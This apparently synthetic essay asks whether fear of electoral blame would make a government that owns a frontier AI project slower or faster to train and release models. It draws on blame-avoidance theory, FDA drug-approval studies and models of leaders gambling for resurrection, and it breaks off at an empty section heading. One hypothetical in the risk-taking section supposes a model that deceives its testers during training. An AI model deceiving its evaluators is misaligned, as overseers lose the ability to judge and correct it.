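# Fear of blame and government risk-taking with technology: would elections make a state-owned frontier AI project more cautious?

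## Blame avoidance and the question it raises about a state-owned AI project

Since 2024, several writers and official bodies have proposed that one or more governments build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems or take over the companies that do. A common worry is that leaders who face elections would rush such a project to have results to show voters. A counterargument from political science holds that elected politicians fear a visible failure more than they want a success, so a government that owned an AI project might slow it down before an election, when a disaster would lose them the most votes.

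Political scientists call the motive behind this counterargument *blame avoidance*, or acting to escape punishment for bad outcomes. They contrast it with *credit claiming*, or acting to win voters' gratitude for good ones. Both motives depend on *retrospective voting*, in which voters judge an incumbent by what happened during the term, whether or not the incumbent caused it. The case for expecting blame to outweigh credit rests on *negativity bias*, the tendency to react more strongly to a loss or bad news than to an equal gain or good news.

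A made-up example shows how the strength of voters' bias towards bad news can change a leader's decision. Suppose a government can release a new AI model a month before an election. A smooth release would gain it 2 percentage points of the vote. Advisers put the chance of a disaster at 10 per cent, and a disaster would lose it 10 points if voters weighed bad news no more heavily than good. Without the bias, the expected gain is 1.8 points (0.9 × 2) and the expected loss is 1 point (0.1 × 10), so a leader who counts votes goes ahead. If voters react twice as strongly to bad news, the expected loss rises to 2 points and the leader waits.

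But if the advisers' estimate is 1 per cent, the same leader, facing the same voters, releases the model with little hesitation, because the expected gain is 1.98 points and the expected loss is 0.2. So fear of blame holds back a release only if the people in charge believe that something may well go wrong. They must also expect what this literature would count as a visible disaster, a harm that the public notices, dates and connects to an identifiable decision. If nobody can trace the harm to the release, L is close to zero. The calculation also assumes a leader who cares about the average number of votes. A leader who is far behind in the polls cares about the chance of catching up, which can lead to the opposite decision.

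### Weaver's argument

The standard account of blame avoidance is *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) by Kent Weaver, a political scientist then at the Brookings Institution. Weaver argued that politicians may want good policy, credit, and freedom from blame, and that they put freedom from blame first because of negativity bias. If the people who lose from a decision punish politicians more than the people who gain reward them, politicians are more likely to stay in office by avoiding blame than by seeking credit.

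The ranking matters most for a policy that would help more people than it hurts. A politician who cared only about good policy, or only about credit, would probably adopt it. One who wants to avoid blame may drop it, because the people it hurts will remember it when they vote and most of the people it helps will not.

Weaver derived a set of strategies from this motive, and Christopher Hood later classified them more fully. Agenda limitation means keeping a politically damaging choice from coming up for decision. Passing the buck means making somebody else decide, and scapegoating means blaming somebody else. Jumping on the bandwagon, which Weaver also calls defection, means abandoning a position once it has become unpopular. Ministers in charge of an AI project could use all four. They could put off the evaluation that might show a model to be dangerous, leave the release decision to a contractor,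 blame the contractor afterwards, and then join the public call for a halt. None of these steps would make a disaster less likely, and putting off the evaluation would make one more likely.

Weaver also concluded that politicians will sometimes surrender their discretion over a decision, even where it offers them good chances to claim credit. Members of the US Congress, for example, used to vote for each increase in Social Security, the public pension, and could claim credit for it. In 1972 they passed a law that tied the benefit to consumer prices, which made the increases automatic. For an AI project, the equivalent would be an independent panel with the final say on releases, or a fixed rule that halts training when a model fails a safety test. A leader who set up either would give up a chance to claim credit for a success in return for protection from blame for a scandal. This is perhaps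 the most hopeful reading of Weaver for anyone who wants a cautious project, since such a rule would also bind the leader in the months before an election.

Weaver's cases concern unpopular policies, such as benefit cuts, rather than accidents. A politician who cuts a pension knows that the loss will occur and roughly who will bear it, while one who approves a risky AI model knows only that a loss might occur, perhaps after they have left office. Doing nothing is also fairly safe in the pension case, because people don't protest against a cut that was never made. Holding back on AI may not be safe, because voters could see the delay as a failure if a rival country takes the lead.

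*From Claiming Credit to Avoiding Blame*, a study of US asbestos policy from the 1920s to the 1980s, applies the idea to a physical hazard. In its theory, politicians seek credit and avoid blame mainly by controlling information, making it harder for the public to find out what is going on. Public perceptions are partly a result of that effort and partly a constraint on politicians that changes over time regardless of what Congress does. The study gives some support for applying Weaver's idea to dangerous technology, but little for expecting blame avoidance to produce caution, because officials who can keep a hazard obscure have less need to reduce it. Asbestos also harms people over decades, so it is a better analogy for gradual AI harms than for sudden ones.

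The research note *On credit and blame* (2017) traces how policy scholars since Weaver have used the motives of claiming credit and avoiding blame to explain a wide range of conduct, from keeping issues off the agenda to commissioning flattering evaluations, and warns that neither motive is well understood. Blame avoidance is a loose enough concept to explain any decision after the fact. A leader who halts an AI project may fear blame for an accident, and a leader who speeds it up may fear blame for losing a race. The theory can predict a leader's choice only if we know beforehand which failure voters would punish more. Scholars also distinguish avoiding blame before anything has gone wrong from avoiding it after a failure, and only the first could prevent a disaster.

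### What a government-owned project would be

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models that exist at a given time. In a state-owned frontier project, one or more states would both own the organisation that trains these models and decide when it starts a training run or releases a model. A government that only buys AI services, funds research or holds a small block of shares does not make those decisions, so voters would have less reason to hold it responsible for the result.

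A *pause* is a halt to training or deployment because a model may be dangerous. The owner might stop a training run partway through, keep a finished model from its intended users, or withdraw one already in service, while researchers tested or repaired it. Expensive computing equipment would stand idle or go to other work. The agencies waiting for the model, the contractors and the finance ministry would feel the losses immediately and could complain. If the pause prevented a disaster, nobody would see the disaster it prevented. Leaders therefore risk blame for pausing too, and the caution argument holds only if they would fear that blame less than they fear an accident.

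The best-known official proposal is in the *2024 Report to Congress Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2024) by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress on China. All 12 members voted for the report. Its first recommendation was that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program", after the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb, to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains. It asked for multiyear contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for a "DX rating", the defence department's highest priority for supplies.

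Despite its name, the recommendation does not mention state ownership. The government would provide the money, set the goal and remove obstacles, while private companies would presumably keep owning the laboratories. The recommendation also does not provide for a pause. A president who wanted to avoid blame might well choose this arrangement, because it would allow the president to share the credit for a success and still blame a contractor for a failure.

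The philosopher Will MacAskill describes a joint project in far more detail in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026), a note he calls closer to work in progress than to a finished proposal. His scheme, "Intelsat for AGI", is named after the international satellite organisation. Its founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, and countries that the chip supply chain depends on, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would invest in the project, contract development out to one or more companies, and ban all frontier training outside it.

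MacAskill wants this monopoly largely because a project with no close competitor could pause more easily. He thinks that being able to stop for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. He would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, and accepts that this would bring AGI sooner in exchange for more control over its development. His main doubts concern bureaucracy, poor decisions and the concentration of power, and he does not list elections among them.

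MacAskill's voting rules would nonetheless shape what an elected leader could do. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, and most decisions would need only a simple majority. Deploying a model, releasing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or changing its fundamental aims would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. If those rules held, an American president could probably speed up or slow down training before an election alone, but would need allies' agreement to deploy a new model in time for the campaign. The leaders of all the founding members would also have access to kill switches in the data centres. MacAskill included these to stop the United States from seizing the project, but a leader facing an election could presumably also use one to halt work that seemed politically risky.

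### The quarrel over nationalisation and the position in 2026

By the summer of 2026, public ownership of AI had moved from speculative writing into ordinary politics. Senator Bernie Sanders called for the government to own half of the large AI companies, as Adam Thierer notes in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Thierer opposes public ownership in every form, from outright ownership to small equity stakes. He argues mainly that competition among firms reveals which ideas work, and that nationalisation would replace it with political decisions about which firms to support and which technical solutions to build. Khanna (2026) similarly argued in *Who should own AI?*, published in Singapore's *Straits Times*, that the state would do better as a referee than as the main player.

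On the other side, Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, likened AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argued that a society cannot leave such a thing in the hands of oligarchs. He published on 30 October, four days before the US midterm elections. Ackerman distrusts owners who do not answer to the public, whereas Thierer distrusts decisions made by people who do. Research on blame could help here, because which of them is right about safety depends partly on what officials do when they expect voters to punish them.

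No government appears to own a frontier AI project in December 2026, though the most direct evidence is some months old. The fullest account is The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, written after a US executive order of June 2026. It describes the leading American laboratories as privately owned and the United States as "not close to formal nationalization". It adds that China steers its laboratories through licensing, procurement and access to computing power, and has little need to seize them. Ackerman's article shows that the American companies were still privately owned at the end of October.

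Some smaller steps towards ownership were under discussion. OpenAI had talked about giving the US government a 5 per cent stake, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Reuters in *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). Anthropic had held no such talks with the White House, according to *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (PYMNTS, 2026), although a month earlier Thierer had cited reports of preliminary discussions with both companies. A 5 per cent stake would not make either company a government-owned project in the sense used here.

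Government control of frontier AI has advanced further than government ownership. The June order created a voluntary channel for laboratories to give the government access to new models before release, with a 30-day testing period. According to the Cairo Review, the government also directed a temporary restriction on access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 after coming to believe that users could bypass its safeguards. So officials can already delay a model that they do not own, and might already face blame for failing to. The same analysis suggests that outright nationalisation would come only after lighter controls had failed or a crisis had struck, such as a catastrophic cyberattack or a military confrontation. The first leaders to own a frontier project might therefore take it over while a disaster was fresh in voters' minds, which would push them towards caution, or while a rival seemed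 to be pulling ahead, which would push them towards speed.

There are three views on what such leaders would do as an election approached. The *caution view* is that fear of blame makes elected governments avoid technological risk, especially near elections. The *risk-taking view* is that electoral pressure makes leaders accept more risk. The *blame-shifting view* is that fear of blame changes who answers for a decision and what officials put on record, but has little effect on how much risk the government takes.

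## The case that fear of blame makes governments cautious

The caution view holds that voters can trace a technology's harms to a government decision more easily than its benefits. Suppose a state-owned project releases a model and criminals use it to shut down hospital computers for a week. Journalists can date the attack, interview patients' families and find out who approved the release. If the release goes well, the benefits might be shorter queues at the tax office or a quicker search for new antibiotics. These would arrive over several years, and few voters would connect them with the minister who approved the model.

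State ownership also makes it harder for ministers to blame a company. After an accident at a private laboratory, they can say that the company broke the rules or hid the danger. That claim is harder to make when the government hired the staff, bought the computers and chose the release date. Leaders have more to fear from an accident when voters can easily tell which person or party is responsible for it, which political scientists call *clarity of responsibility*.

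An approaching election should strengthen the preference for delay. If a release is due two months before the vote, an accident could easily happen before polling day, but most of the benefits would take longer to appear. By waiting until the week after the vote, the government loses very little credit and removes any chance that the model causes a scandal during the campaign. The wait is shorter when the release is due closer to the election, so the government gives up less by waiting. Germany's decision to shut nuclear reactors in 2011, after the Fukushima accident and shortly before state elections, may be an example.

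A delay of this kind protects the leader more reliably than it protects the public. The model becomes safer if testers use the two months to find and repair faults. Otherwise, the same accident may happen later, when the government has years to recover from it.

### Two kinds of mistake at the drug agency

The best-documented example of such caution is drug approval at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines. Patients can die because reviewers approve a harmful drug or delay a useful one, but only the victims of a harmful approval can be identified. A doctor may connect a patient's injury with a prescribed drug, whereas the family of a patient who dies waiting for a useful drug will attribute the death to the disease. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) places these patients in an "invisible graveyard".

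In an article for the Hoover Institution, former FDA official Henry Miller gives the 1976 swine flu vaccine as a classic example of a harmful approval. The vaccine worked, but the epidemic never came, and a small number of people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, which temporarily paralysed them. Journalists and members of Congress attacked the developers and the regulators. In a passage reprinted in *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, Miller also recalls a supervisor who agreed that a drug was safe and effective but would not sign the approval. If anything went wrong, the supervisor argued, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly".

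Officials had some reason to expect this treatment. Pandolfi's *The Invisible Graveyard* quotes Alexander Schmidt, a former FDA commissioner, who could not find one case of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising approvals were too frequent for his staff to count. Most of the people who repeat these stories want faster approvals, and a few recollections cannot establish how often fear decided a case. But they describe the motive clearly, and Schmidt's remark fits the theory closely, since in his account the politicians who oversaw the agency punished mistaken approvals and ignored mistaken refusals.

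The thalidomide episode did more than any other to form the agency's habits. The sedative caused severe birth defects in Europe around 1960. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had held up the American application, and President Kennedy gave her an award for it. The Cato Institute (2024) points out that the FDA was still reviewing the drug when the harm came to light and might well have approved it eventually. But according to a commentary quoted in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Drug Approvals and Deadly Delays*, Kelsey's colleagues learned from her honours that an official gets no credit for lives saved by a quick approval.

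Kelsey's case is unusual because the public credited a cautious official with preventing a disaster. Americans could see what they had avoided because the drug had already harmed people in Europe. A leader who paused an AI model would have such proof only if another country released a similar model and was harmed by it.

Thalidomide also changed the law. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, doubts that Congress would have passed its 1962 drug amendments without the scandal. Until then, a company could sell a new drug unless the FDA blocked it on safety grounds within 180 days. The amendments removed the time limit, required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and gave the agency control over clinical trials. An official who feared blame could then keep a drug off the market by delaying a decision.

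### What researchers have measured

The economist Peltzman found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new chemical formulas each year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To separate the effect of the law from other changes, he fitted a statistical model to the years before the amendments, using the size of the drug market and spending on doctors. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962 if the law had stayed the same, roughly 25 more than companies introduced. The United States also fell behind Britain, which had not passed the American law. It had introduced slightly more new drugs than Britain in 1960–61, but only about half as many in 1966–71.

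Peltzman concluded that patients had lost far more from missing useful drugs than they had saved by not buying useless ones. He put the net loss as equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on drug purchases. He did not estimate how much safer drugs became, which is an important omission because thalidomide prompted the law. His figures also include the cost of the trials that companies now had to run, which would have reduced the number of new drugs even if no reviewer had feared blame. His results are therefore better evidence of how a legislature reacts to a visible disaster than of how fear of blame affects officials' everyday decisions.

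Later estimates also suggest that delaying approval can do considerable harm. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* (2026) reports that the usual statistical standard allows a 2.5 per cent chance of approving a drug that doesn't work, while for pancreatic cancer, a calculation that also weighs the harm of rejecting a drug that works would allow about 24 to 28 per cent. Casey Mulligan's *Peltzman Revisited* finds unprecedented net benefits from the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020. Neither result shows that fear of blame makes reviewers cautious, since they may keep to a strict standard of proof because scientists generally do.

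The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has studied the motive more directly. He argues that FDA officials protect their reputation with Congress, doctors, companies and patients, and are most cautious where a harmful approval would damage it most. In *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval* (2002), he examined how long reviews took between 1977 and 2000. Review times did not change when control of Congress or the presidency did, but they were shorter for diseases that received more news coverage and had a wealthy patient organisation. AIDS is the standard example. Activists drew attention to patients who died waiting for drugs, which made delay embarrassing for the agency.

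This seriously qualifies the caution view, because it means officials hurry when somebody can blame them for waiting. The agencies and contractors that would lose from a pause in an AI project have offices in the capital and good contacts with journalists, so they would resemble the rich patient groups in Carpenter's data more than the patients nobody counted.

A second qualification is that fear of blame can make officials less careful, as it did when the FDA faced deadlines for reviewing drugs. In 1992 Congress let the agency collect fees from drug companies and expected faster decisions in return. Carpenter and his colleagues later found that approvals bunched just before the new deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to need serious safety warnings or to leave the market for safety reasons. In Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008),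 Carpenter explained that the agency mainly feared criticism from investors, analysts and patient groups if it missed a date. His team had shown that doubling the penalty for lateness could increase errors fourfold or more. A publicly promised launch date for an AI model could have the same effect.

Forrest, Lodge and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, reviewed 15 empirical studies, including several of Carpenter's. Some of the delay had causes unrelated to fear, such as too few staff. One study found that reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 extra staff. Forrest and colleagues warn that two research programmes produced more than half of the studies, and that ten of the 15 mainly measured review speed rather than whether the FDA approved the drug. None of the 15 appears to have tested whether the agency becomes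 more cautious before elections, which is the part of the caution view that matters most here.

Their review also covers how often the FDA follows the votes of its advisory committees, which are panels of outside experts. When the agency and its advisers disagreed between 2010 and 2015, the FDA had usually refused a product that the panel supported, as one would expect if officials fear blame more than their advisers do. But a study of 2010 to 2021 found that the agency approved drugs more often than its panels recommended. In 2021 it approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, against its advisers' recommendation, and a congressional inquiry followed. Senior regulators interviewed in 2012 also described the FDA as more willing to take risks than its European counterpart, so its reputation for caution depends partly on which agency it is compared with.

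### The agency in 2025 and 2026

The FDA's recent behaviour is even harder to attribute to fear of visible harm. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Blocking Breakthroughs* (2026), which argues for a less restrictive agency, finds that rejections grew as a share of decisions over the past decade, rising sharply from 2024 to 2025. The FDA counts 19 rejection letters for 18 novel drugs in 2025. But it also approved 58 novel drugs that year, and its median review times matched the official targets, according to Citeline's *US FDA Inconsistency?*.

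Disorder may explain some of the rejections. BioSpace's *Deep dive* (2026) reports that the agency lost about 3,500 staff, that its main drug centre had five directors in one year, and that reversals of guidance led to rejections companies had not expected. PharmaVoice reported that early in 2026 the agency declined to review Moderna's new flu vaccine, then reversed that decision eight days later. Officials who were only trying to avoid blame would probably have behaved more predictably.

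Over the same period, the agency's politically appointed leaders pushed for speed. Commissioner Marty Makary created a voucher programme for quick reviews of drugs that fit national priorities. Axios' *FDA chief's bid to speed drug reviews hits turbulence* (2026) describes worries in Congress and the medical profession about rushed, political decisions. In February the FDA made one good clinical trial the normal basis for approval, instead of two, according to BioSpace's *FDA Policy Tracker 2026* (2026). Later that month, *This Week at FDA* (Al-Faruque, 2026) relayed reports that the agency would offer reviewers bonuses for faster work.

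All of this happened in the months before the November 2026 midterms. Makary may have wanted speed for reasons unrelated to votes, and one year is weak evidence. Still, the caution view predicts that political appointees will discourage quick approvals as an election approaches, and these appointees encouraged them.

### Experiments with sitting politicians

Drug reviewers are not politicians, so it helps to know how politicians make decisions. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) gave the same series of hypothetical choices to serving legislators in Belgium, Canada and Israel and to ordinary citizens.

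One experiment measured attachment to the status quo by asking 377 politicians and 4,375 citizens to choose between two economic plans. One plan had 3 per cent growth and a 3 per cent budget deficit, and the other had 5 per cent of each. The researchers presented the 3 per cent plan as existing policy to some participants and the 5 per cent plan as existing policy to the rest. According to the study's supporting materials, 67 per cent of politicians and 64 per cent of citizens chose whichever plan was described as existing policy. About 69 per cent of politicians picked the 3 per cent plan when it was the status quo, compared with about 34 per cent when it was the alternative.

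The evidence that politicians are *more* attached to the status quo than other people is much weaker. The margins of error for the two groups overlap. Belgian politicians, who made up two thirds of the politicians studied, were no more attached to it than Belgian citizens were. Most of the overall gap comes from 74 Canadians.

Some participants also read a version that made them more accountable for the choice. If fear of blame produced caution, these politicians should have kept to existing policy more often. The share who did so fell slightly, from 70 to 65 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance. Sheffer (2019), in *Political Accountability, Legislator Gender, and the Status Quo Bias*, found that this average combined opposite reactions. Greater accountability made women in office more attached to the status quo and men in office more willing to abandon it. Ordinary citizens showed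 no such difference between women and men. This result can't reliably predict a particular leader's decision, but it suggests that accountability has no uniform effect on caution.

Another experiment concerned sunk costs, meaning money already spent that cannot be recovered. Sheffer and colleagues described a $500 million government loan programme that had fallen short of its target by either $50 million or $200 million. The department wanted another $100 million to extend it for a year. Of 382 politicians, 84 per cent voted to continue, compared with 71 per cent of 4,415 citizens. The gap is far too large to be chance, and it is a problem for the caution view because it implies that politicians are especially reluctant to stop a disappointing programme.

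Most of the politicians supported extending the programme. Sheffer and colleagues read this as escalating commitment to a past investment, but that reading is open to doubt. The officials in the story predicted that the extension would recover all the money, so a politician who trusted them had a sensible reason to vote yes. A bigger loss also didn't make politicians more willing to continue, since 81 per cent supported the extension after the $200 million shortfall and 86 per cent after the $50 million one.

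For half the participants, the story took place a month before an election, with reporters asking for an answer. Among politicians, 81 per cent chose to continue in this version and 86 per cent in the other. The drop fits the view that fear of blame makes governments cautious, but it could be chance, and most politicians still chose to continue with an election near. The experiment involved a loan programme, which cannot kill anyone, so it doesn't show how politicians would react to a deadly risk.

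A question about a disease outbreak came closer to that kind of danger. The researchers asked 154 politicians to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. When the question described the outcomes as lives saved, 41 per cent gambled, compared with 80 per cent when it described them as deaths. Citizens reacted in much the same way. A leader who sees an AI project as protecting a national lead might therefore be careful with it, while one who thinks the country is already losing might risk using an untested model.

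### From drug approval to a state-owned AI project

The argument is in one respect stronger for a state-owned AI project, because the minister in charge would have no company to share the blame with. The FDA doesn't make the drugs it approves, so when one causes harm, the company takes much of the blame. If drug reviewers are cautious even though they share the blame, a minister who would bear all of it should be more cautious still, although whether publicly owned operators are actually safer is a separate question.

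State ownership would also expose the minister to blame for delay. The FDA commissioner does not have to explain why a drug company has fallen behind its competitors, but the minister would have to explain why the country had fallen behind. The FDA became less careful when it faced criticism for delays, and a minister would face that criticism from the start.

One objection to the comparison is that the FDA is a gatekeeper run mostly by career officials. A reviewer keeps the same job after an election and gains little from a drug's success, so waiting is nearly always the safe choice. A minister may lose office over a failure but may also win votes from a success. Defenders of the caution view can reply that reviewers fear Congress, whose members fear voters, so ministers would feel the same blame sooner and more strongly. But Carpenter found that review times did not change with control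 of Congress or the presidency, so it is doubtful that much electoral pressure reaches reviewers through Congress. The FDA's history supports the narrower claim that people become cautious when they are blamed for harm and get no credit for success. In an AI project, that would fit an independent safety office with the power to refuse a release better than it would fit the minister.

The other objection is that attachment to the status quo favours caution about releasing a model but not about training it. A finished drug stays off the market until an official approves it, and a finished AI model would presumably stay unreleased until somebody signed the order. But a training run, once begun, continues unless somebody stops it, and that person has to defend an unpopular decision and a large bill. Attachment to existing policy and reluctance to end a disappointing programme would both favour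 continuing. This matters because a model can be dangerous before it is released, for instance if a foreign government steals it.

A legislature could change what happens by default, as Congress did for drugs in 1962. The law that set up an AI project could require training to halt after each stage unless the safety office approved the next one. A minister who wanted to avoid blame would then have a reason to leave a doubtful run halted, because restarting it would require a signed approval.

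## The case that elections push leaders to take more risk

The risk-taking view, like the caution view, assumes that leaders fear losing office. Suppose a government is far behind in the polls two months before an election, and its state-owned laboratory could release a model now or after three more months of testing. Waiting would be safer for the public, but the government would probably lose. An early release might change some voters' minds, and if it went wrong, the government would lose an election it expected to lose anyway.

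### Leaders who expect to lose

Political scientists call this behaviour *gambling for resurrection*. A leader who expects to lose office takes a long shot, because failure would be little worse than losing office anyway. The standard account, Downs and Rocke's *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (1994), concerns war. Voters usually know much less than a head of state about whether a foreign intervention is wise, so they judge the decision by how the conflict turned out. They sometimes remove an unlucky leader who made the best possible decision, but the threat of removal discourages leaders from starting reckless wars.

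Once a war is going badly, the same threat of losing office keeps the leader fighting a war that voters would end if they had the same information. Ending the war would confirm the failure, and the leader would lose office. Fighting on leaves some chance of a recovery, and a defeat next year would be no worse for the leader than a defeat now.

An AI project could present a similar choice. Suppose engineers find, halfway through an expensive training run, that the model deceives its testers. If the government announced a halt a month before the election, it would be admitting that its project was in trouble. If it pressed on, the engineers might fix the fault, or the public might not hear of it until after the election. The leader can lose no more than office, however much harm a dangerous model could do to the public.

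Downs and Rocke's argument partly supports the view that elections make leaders more cautious. They argue that voters who punish bad outcomes discourage leaders from starting risky ventures, and encourage risk only when a venture is already failing. Elected leaders might therefore hesitate to begin a dangerous AI project but be slow to halt a training run already under way.

Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, showed that leaders may gamble even when the public is fully informed. The leaders in their model want only to stay in power, which requires the support of more than half of the people who decide whether they stay. Whatever their temperament, they seek risk when the likely outcome of a conflict is too poor to win that support, because a worse outcome would do them little further harm and a much better one could keep them in power. They avoid risk when the likely outcome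 is good enough, because a better one would add little and a much worse one could remove them.

Goemans and Fey's main case is Germany's decision in early 1917 to begin unrestricted submarine warfare. Its leaders knew this would probably bring the United States into the war, but they were desperate for a peace they could present as adequate. They answered to the Kaiser and a narrow elite much more than to voters, so the case is better evidence about desperate leaders than about elections.

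Evidence from elected politicians is less favourable to the theory that desperation makes them take risks. In *Electoral Confidence, Overconfidence, and Risky Behavior*, Sheffer and Loewen (2019) asked members of the Belgian, Canadian and Israeli national parliaments how likely they were to win re-election, and had them choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. The more confident politicians were more willing to gamble, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. Most of the relationship came from overconfidence, the gap between a politician's own estimate and one based on past results or polls. Politicians whose seats were actually unsafe were no more willing to gamble than those whose seats were safe.

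The study covered only 139 legislators, and the statistical link with confidence is fairly weak in the checks in Sheffer and Loewen's online appendix. An ordinary member of parliament also has less at stake in a hypothetical question than a prime minister has in a real decision. But the appendix figures suggest that legislators, on average, rated their chances well above what their past results implied. Leaders gamble for resurrection only if they know they are losing, and many politicians apparently don't realize it when they are. This is only partly reassuring, because a leader who is overconfident about an election may also be overconfident about an AI model.

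### When a gamble pays for the leader and not for the public

Even leaders who aren't desperate may take risks that voters would reject. In *Electoral Competition, Control and Learning*, Dewan and Hortala-Vallve (2016) model when to expect caution and when to expect recklessness. An incumbent can keep the existing policy, which is worth 1 to the public and to the incumbent, or try a reform. The reform succeeds with probability *p*, in which case it is worth *r*, which is more than 1. If it fails, it is worth nothing.

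Voters then re-elect an incumbent whose reform succeeded, because success suggests competence, and remove one whose reform failed. If the incumbent did nothing, voters learn nothing and re-elect with probability *x*. The second term is worth *V* after a success, where *V* is at least 1. After a failure, a new leader can keep the existing policy, so the second term is worth 1 to voters but nothing to the incumbent, who is out of office.

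For voters, the reform is worthwhile if *p*(*r* + *V*) + (1 − *p*) is greater than 2, the value of two terms of the existing policy, or equivalently if *p*(*r* + *V*) is greater than 1 + *p*. The incumbent goes ahead if *p*(*r* + *V*) is greater than 1 + *x*. If *p* is smaller than *x*, the incumbent's threshold is higher than the voters', and the incumbent will turn down some reforms that voters want. If *p* is larger than *x*, the incumbent will attempt some reforms that voters don't want. Dewan and Hortala-Vallve call these errors "fear of failure" and "gambling on success".

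For example, suppose a reform has a 70 per cent chance of success, *r* is 1.2, *V* is 1, and an incumbent who does nothing has an even chance of re-election. Then *p*(*r* + *V*) is 1.54. Voters would want the reform only if this were above 1.7, but the incumbent goes ahead because it is above 1.5. In its first term the reform is worth 0.84 on average, less than the existing policy is worth.

This result is worrying for AI because a single release of a dangerous model may well cause no disaster. If advisers put the chance of a smooth release at 90 or 99 per cent, *p* is higher than almost any incumbent's chance of re-election. A leader who cared only about staying in office would go ahead whenever *p* was higher than *x*, however much harm a failure would do to everyone else.

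Those who expect elections to make leaders more cautious dispute the assumption that success guarantees re-election. If voters hardly notice a smooth release, going ahead doesn't improve a leader's chance of re-election if it succeeds and greatly reduces it if it ends in disaster, so the leader would wait. The model therefore gives a strong reason to expect gambling only when success would be obvious to voters, as it might be if the government promised a new medical treatment or staged a public launch.

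An election campaign can add to the pressure. Dewan and Hortala-Vallve found that incumbents take more risks when a challenger can use the campaign to show competence, even though voters would prefer them to take fewer now that the campaign provides another source of information. An incumbent who does nothing may lose to a challenger who debates well, whereas one whose reform succeeds is safe from the challenger.

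Their best-known illustration of gambling on success is Margaret Thatcher's decision in 1982 to send a task force to recover the Falkland Islands from Argentina. Few people thought it was likely to succeed, and about 900 people died in the fighting, but the victory was a triumph for Thatcher. The example does not fit the model very well, because Argentina had already invaded and doing nothing would probably have been a humiliation. Thatcher's position was closer to that of a leader whose country has fallen behind in AI than to that of one whose country is comfortably ahead.

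In Cugnon de Sévricourt's *Electoral Gambles* (2025), a politician chooses both how much effort to make and how uncertain the result will be. Voters see only the result. If they re-elect anyone whose results meet a certain standard, a politician who expects to fall short can improve their chances of re-election by choosing a policy with a wider range of possible results. This makes both very good and very bad results more likely, but the politician loses office after any result below the standard, no matter how bad it is.

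Cugnon de Sévricourt then let voters anticipate this behaviour. He found that more capable politicians always choose the least risky policy, while less capable ones may choose a riskier policy if they value office enough. This is an exception to economists' usual expectation that politicians who value office more serve voters better. The result depends on some strong assumptions, such as that less capable politicians mind risk less. When weak politicians gamble, voters in the model remove leaders with extremely good results as well as extremely bad ones, because both suggest a gamble. Real voters are unlikely to punish a government because its AI project has done extremely well. If they rewarded it instead, weak leaders would have even more reason to gamble.

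### Governments that will not change course

A government can also take a risk by continuing with a policy that has started to fail. Majumdar and Mukand (2004), in *Policy Gambles*, studied a government that wants voters to think it competent. They found that it may launch a policy that both it and the voters know is unlikely to work, and may persist with a policy after everyone can see evidence of failure. Early in a term, its policies tend to be either too conservative or too radical. Later, its usual error is to persist with a failing policy.

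*The Role of Electoral Incentives for Policy Innovation* (Bernecker, Boyer and Gathmann, 2019) offers a theory of why elections might push leaders to take more risk, simplified here. A competent leader knows which reforms will work and never needs to abandon one. A less competent leader tries a reform without knowing whether it will work, and it fails at first. If the leader abandons it, voters have a failure to punish and the leader is certain to lose, whereas if the leader keeps it, the benefits may still arrive before the election. A leader who cares only about re-election will therefore always keep the reform, even if the public would be better off without it.

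A pause in an AI project is a reversal of this kind, so these theoretical models suggest that it would be hardest to get late in a term. This is compatible with the caution view, since a minister might delay releasing a new AI system until after the vote but refuse to withdraw one already in service. But the theory may not hold if the first sign of failure is frightening. Voters will wait when a welfare reform disappoints in its first year, because it may recover, whereas keeping an AI system in service after it has just helped someone attack a power grid risks a second attack during the campaign.

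Bernecker and colleagues tested part of the theory on US state governors between 1978 and 2007. Until a national reform in 1996, states had to apply to the federal government for a waiver to change their welfare rules. After the reform, they could write most of the rules themselves. The researchers counted waiver applications and later rule changes as experiments. They measured a governor's popularity by their margin at the last election, and identified governors who could not stand again because of term limits.

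Governors who had won narrowly experimented more than those who had won by large margins, which supports the idea that weak leaders take more risks because they have less to lose. But governors who could not stand again experimented more than those seeking re-election, which suggests that elections made governors more cautious overall. The results held when the researchers allowed for ideology, the state legislature and imitation of neighbouring states.

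This is probably the best evidence here from real decisions, and on balance it favours the view that elections make leaders more cautious. It is limited as a guide to AI mainly because a failed welfare rule does its harm gradually, and the governor can change it again. The margin at the last election is also only a rough guide to how a governor expects to do at the next one.

### Choosing between losses

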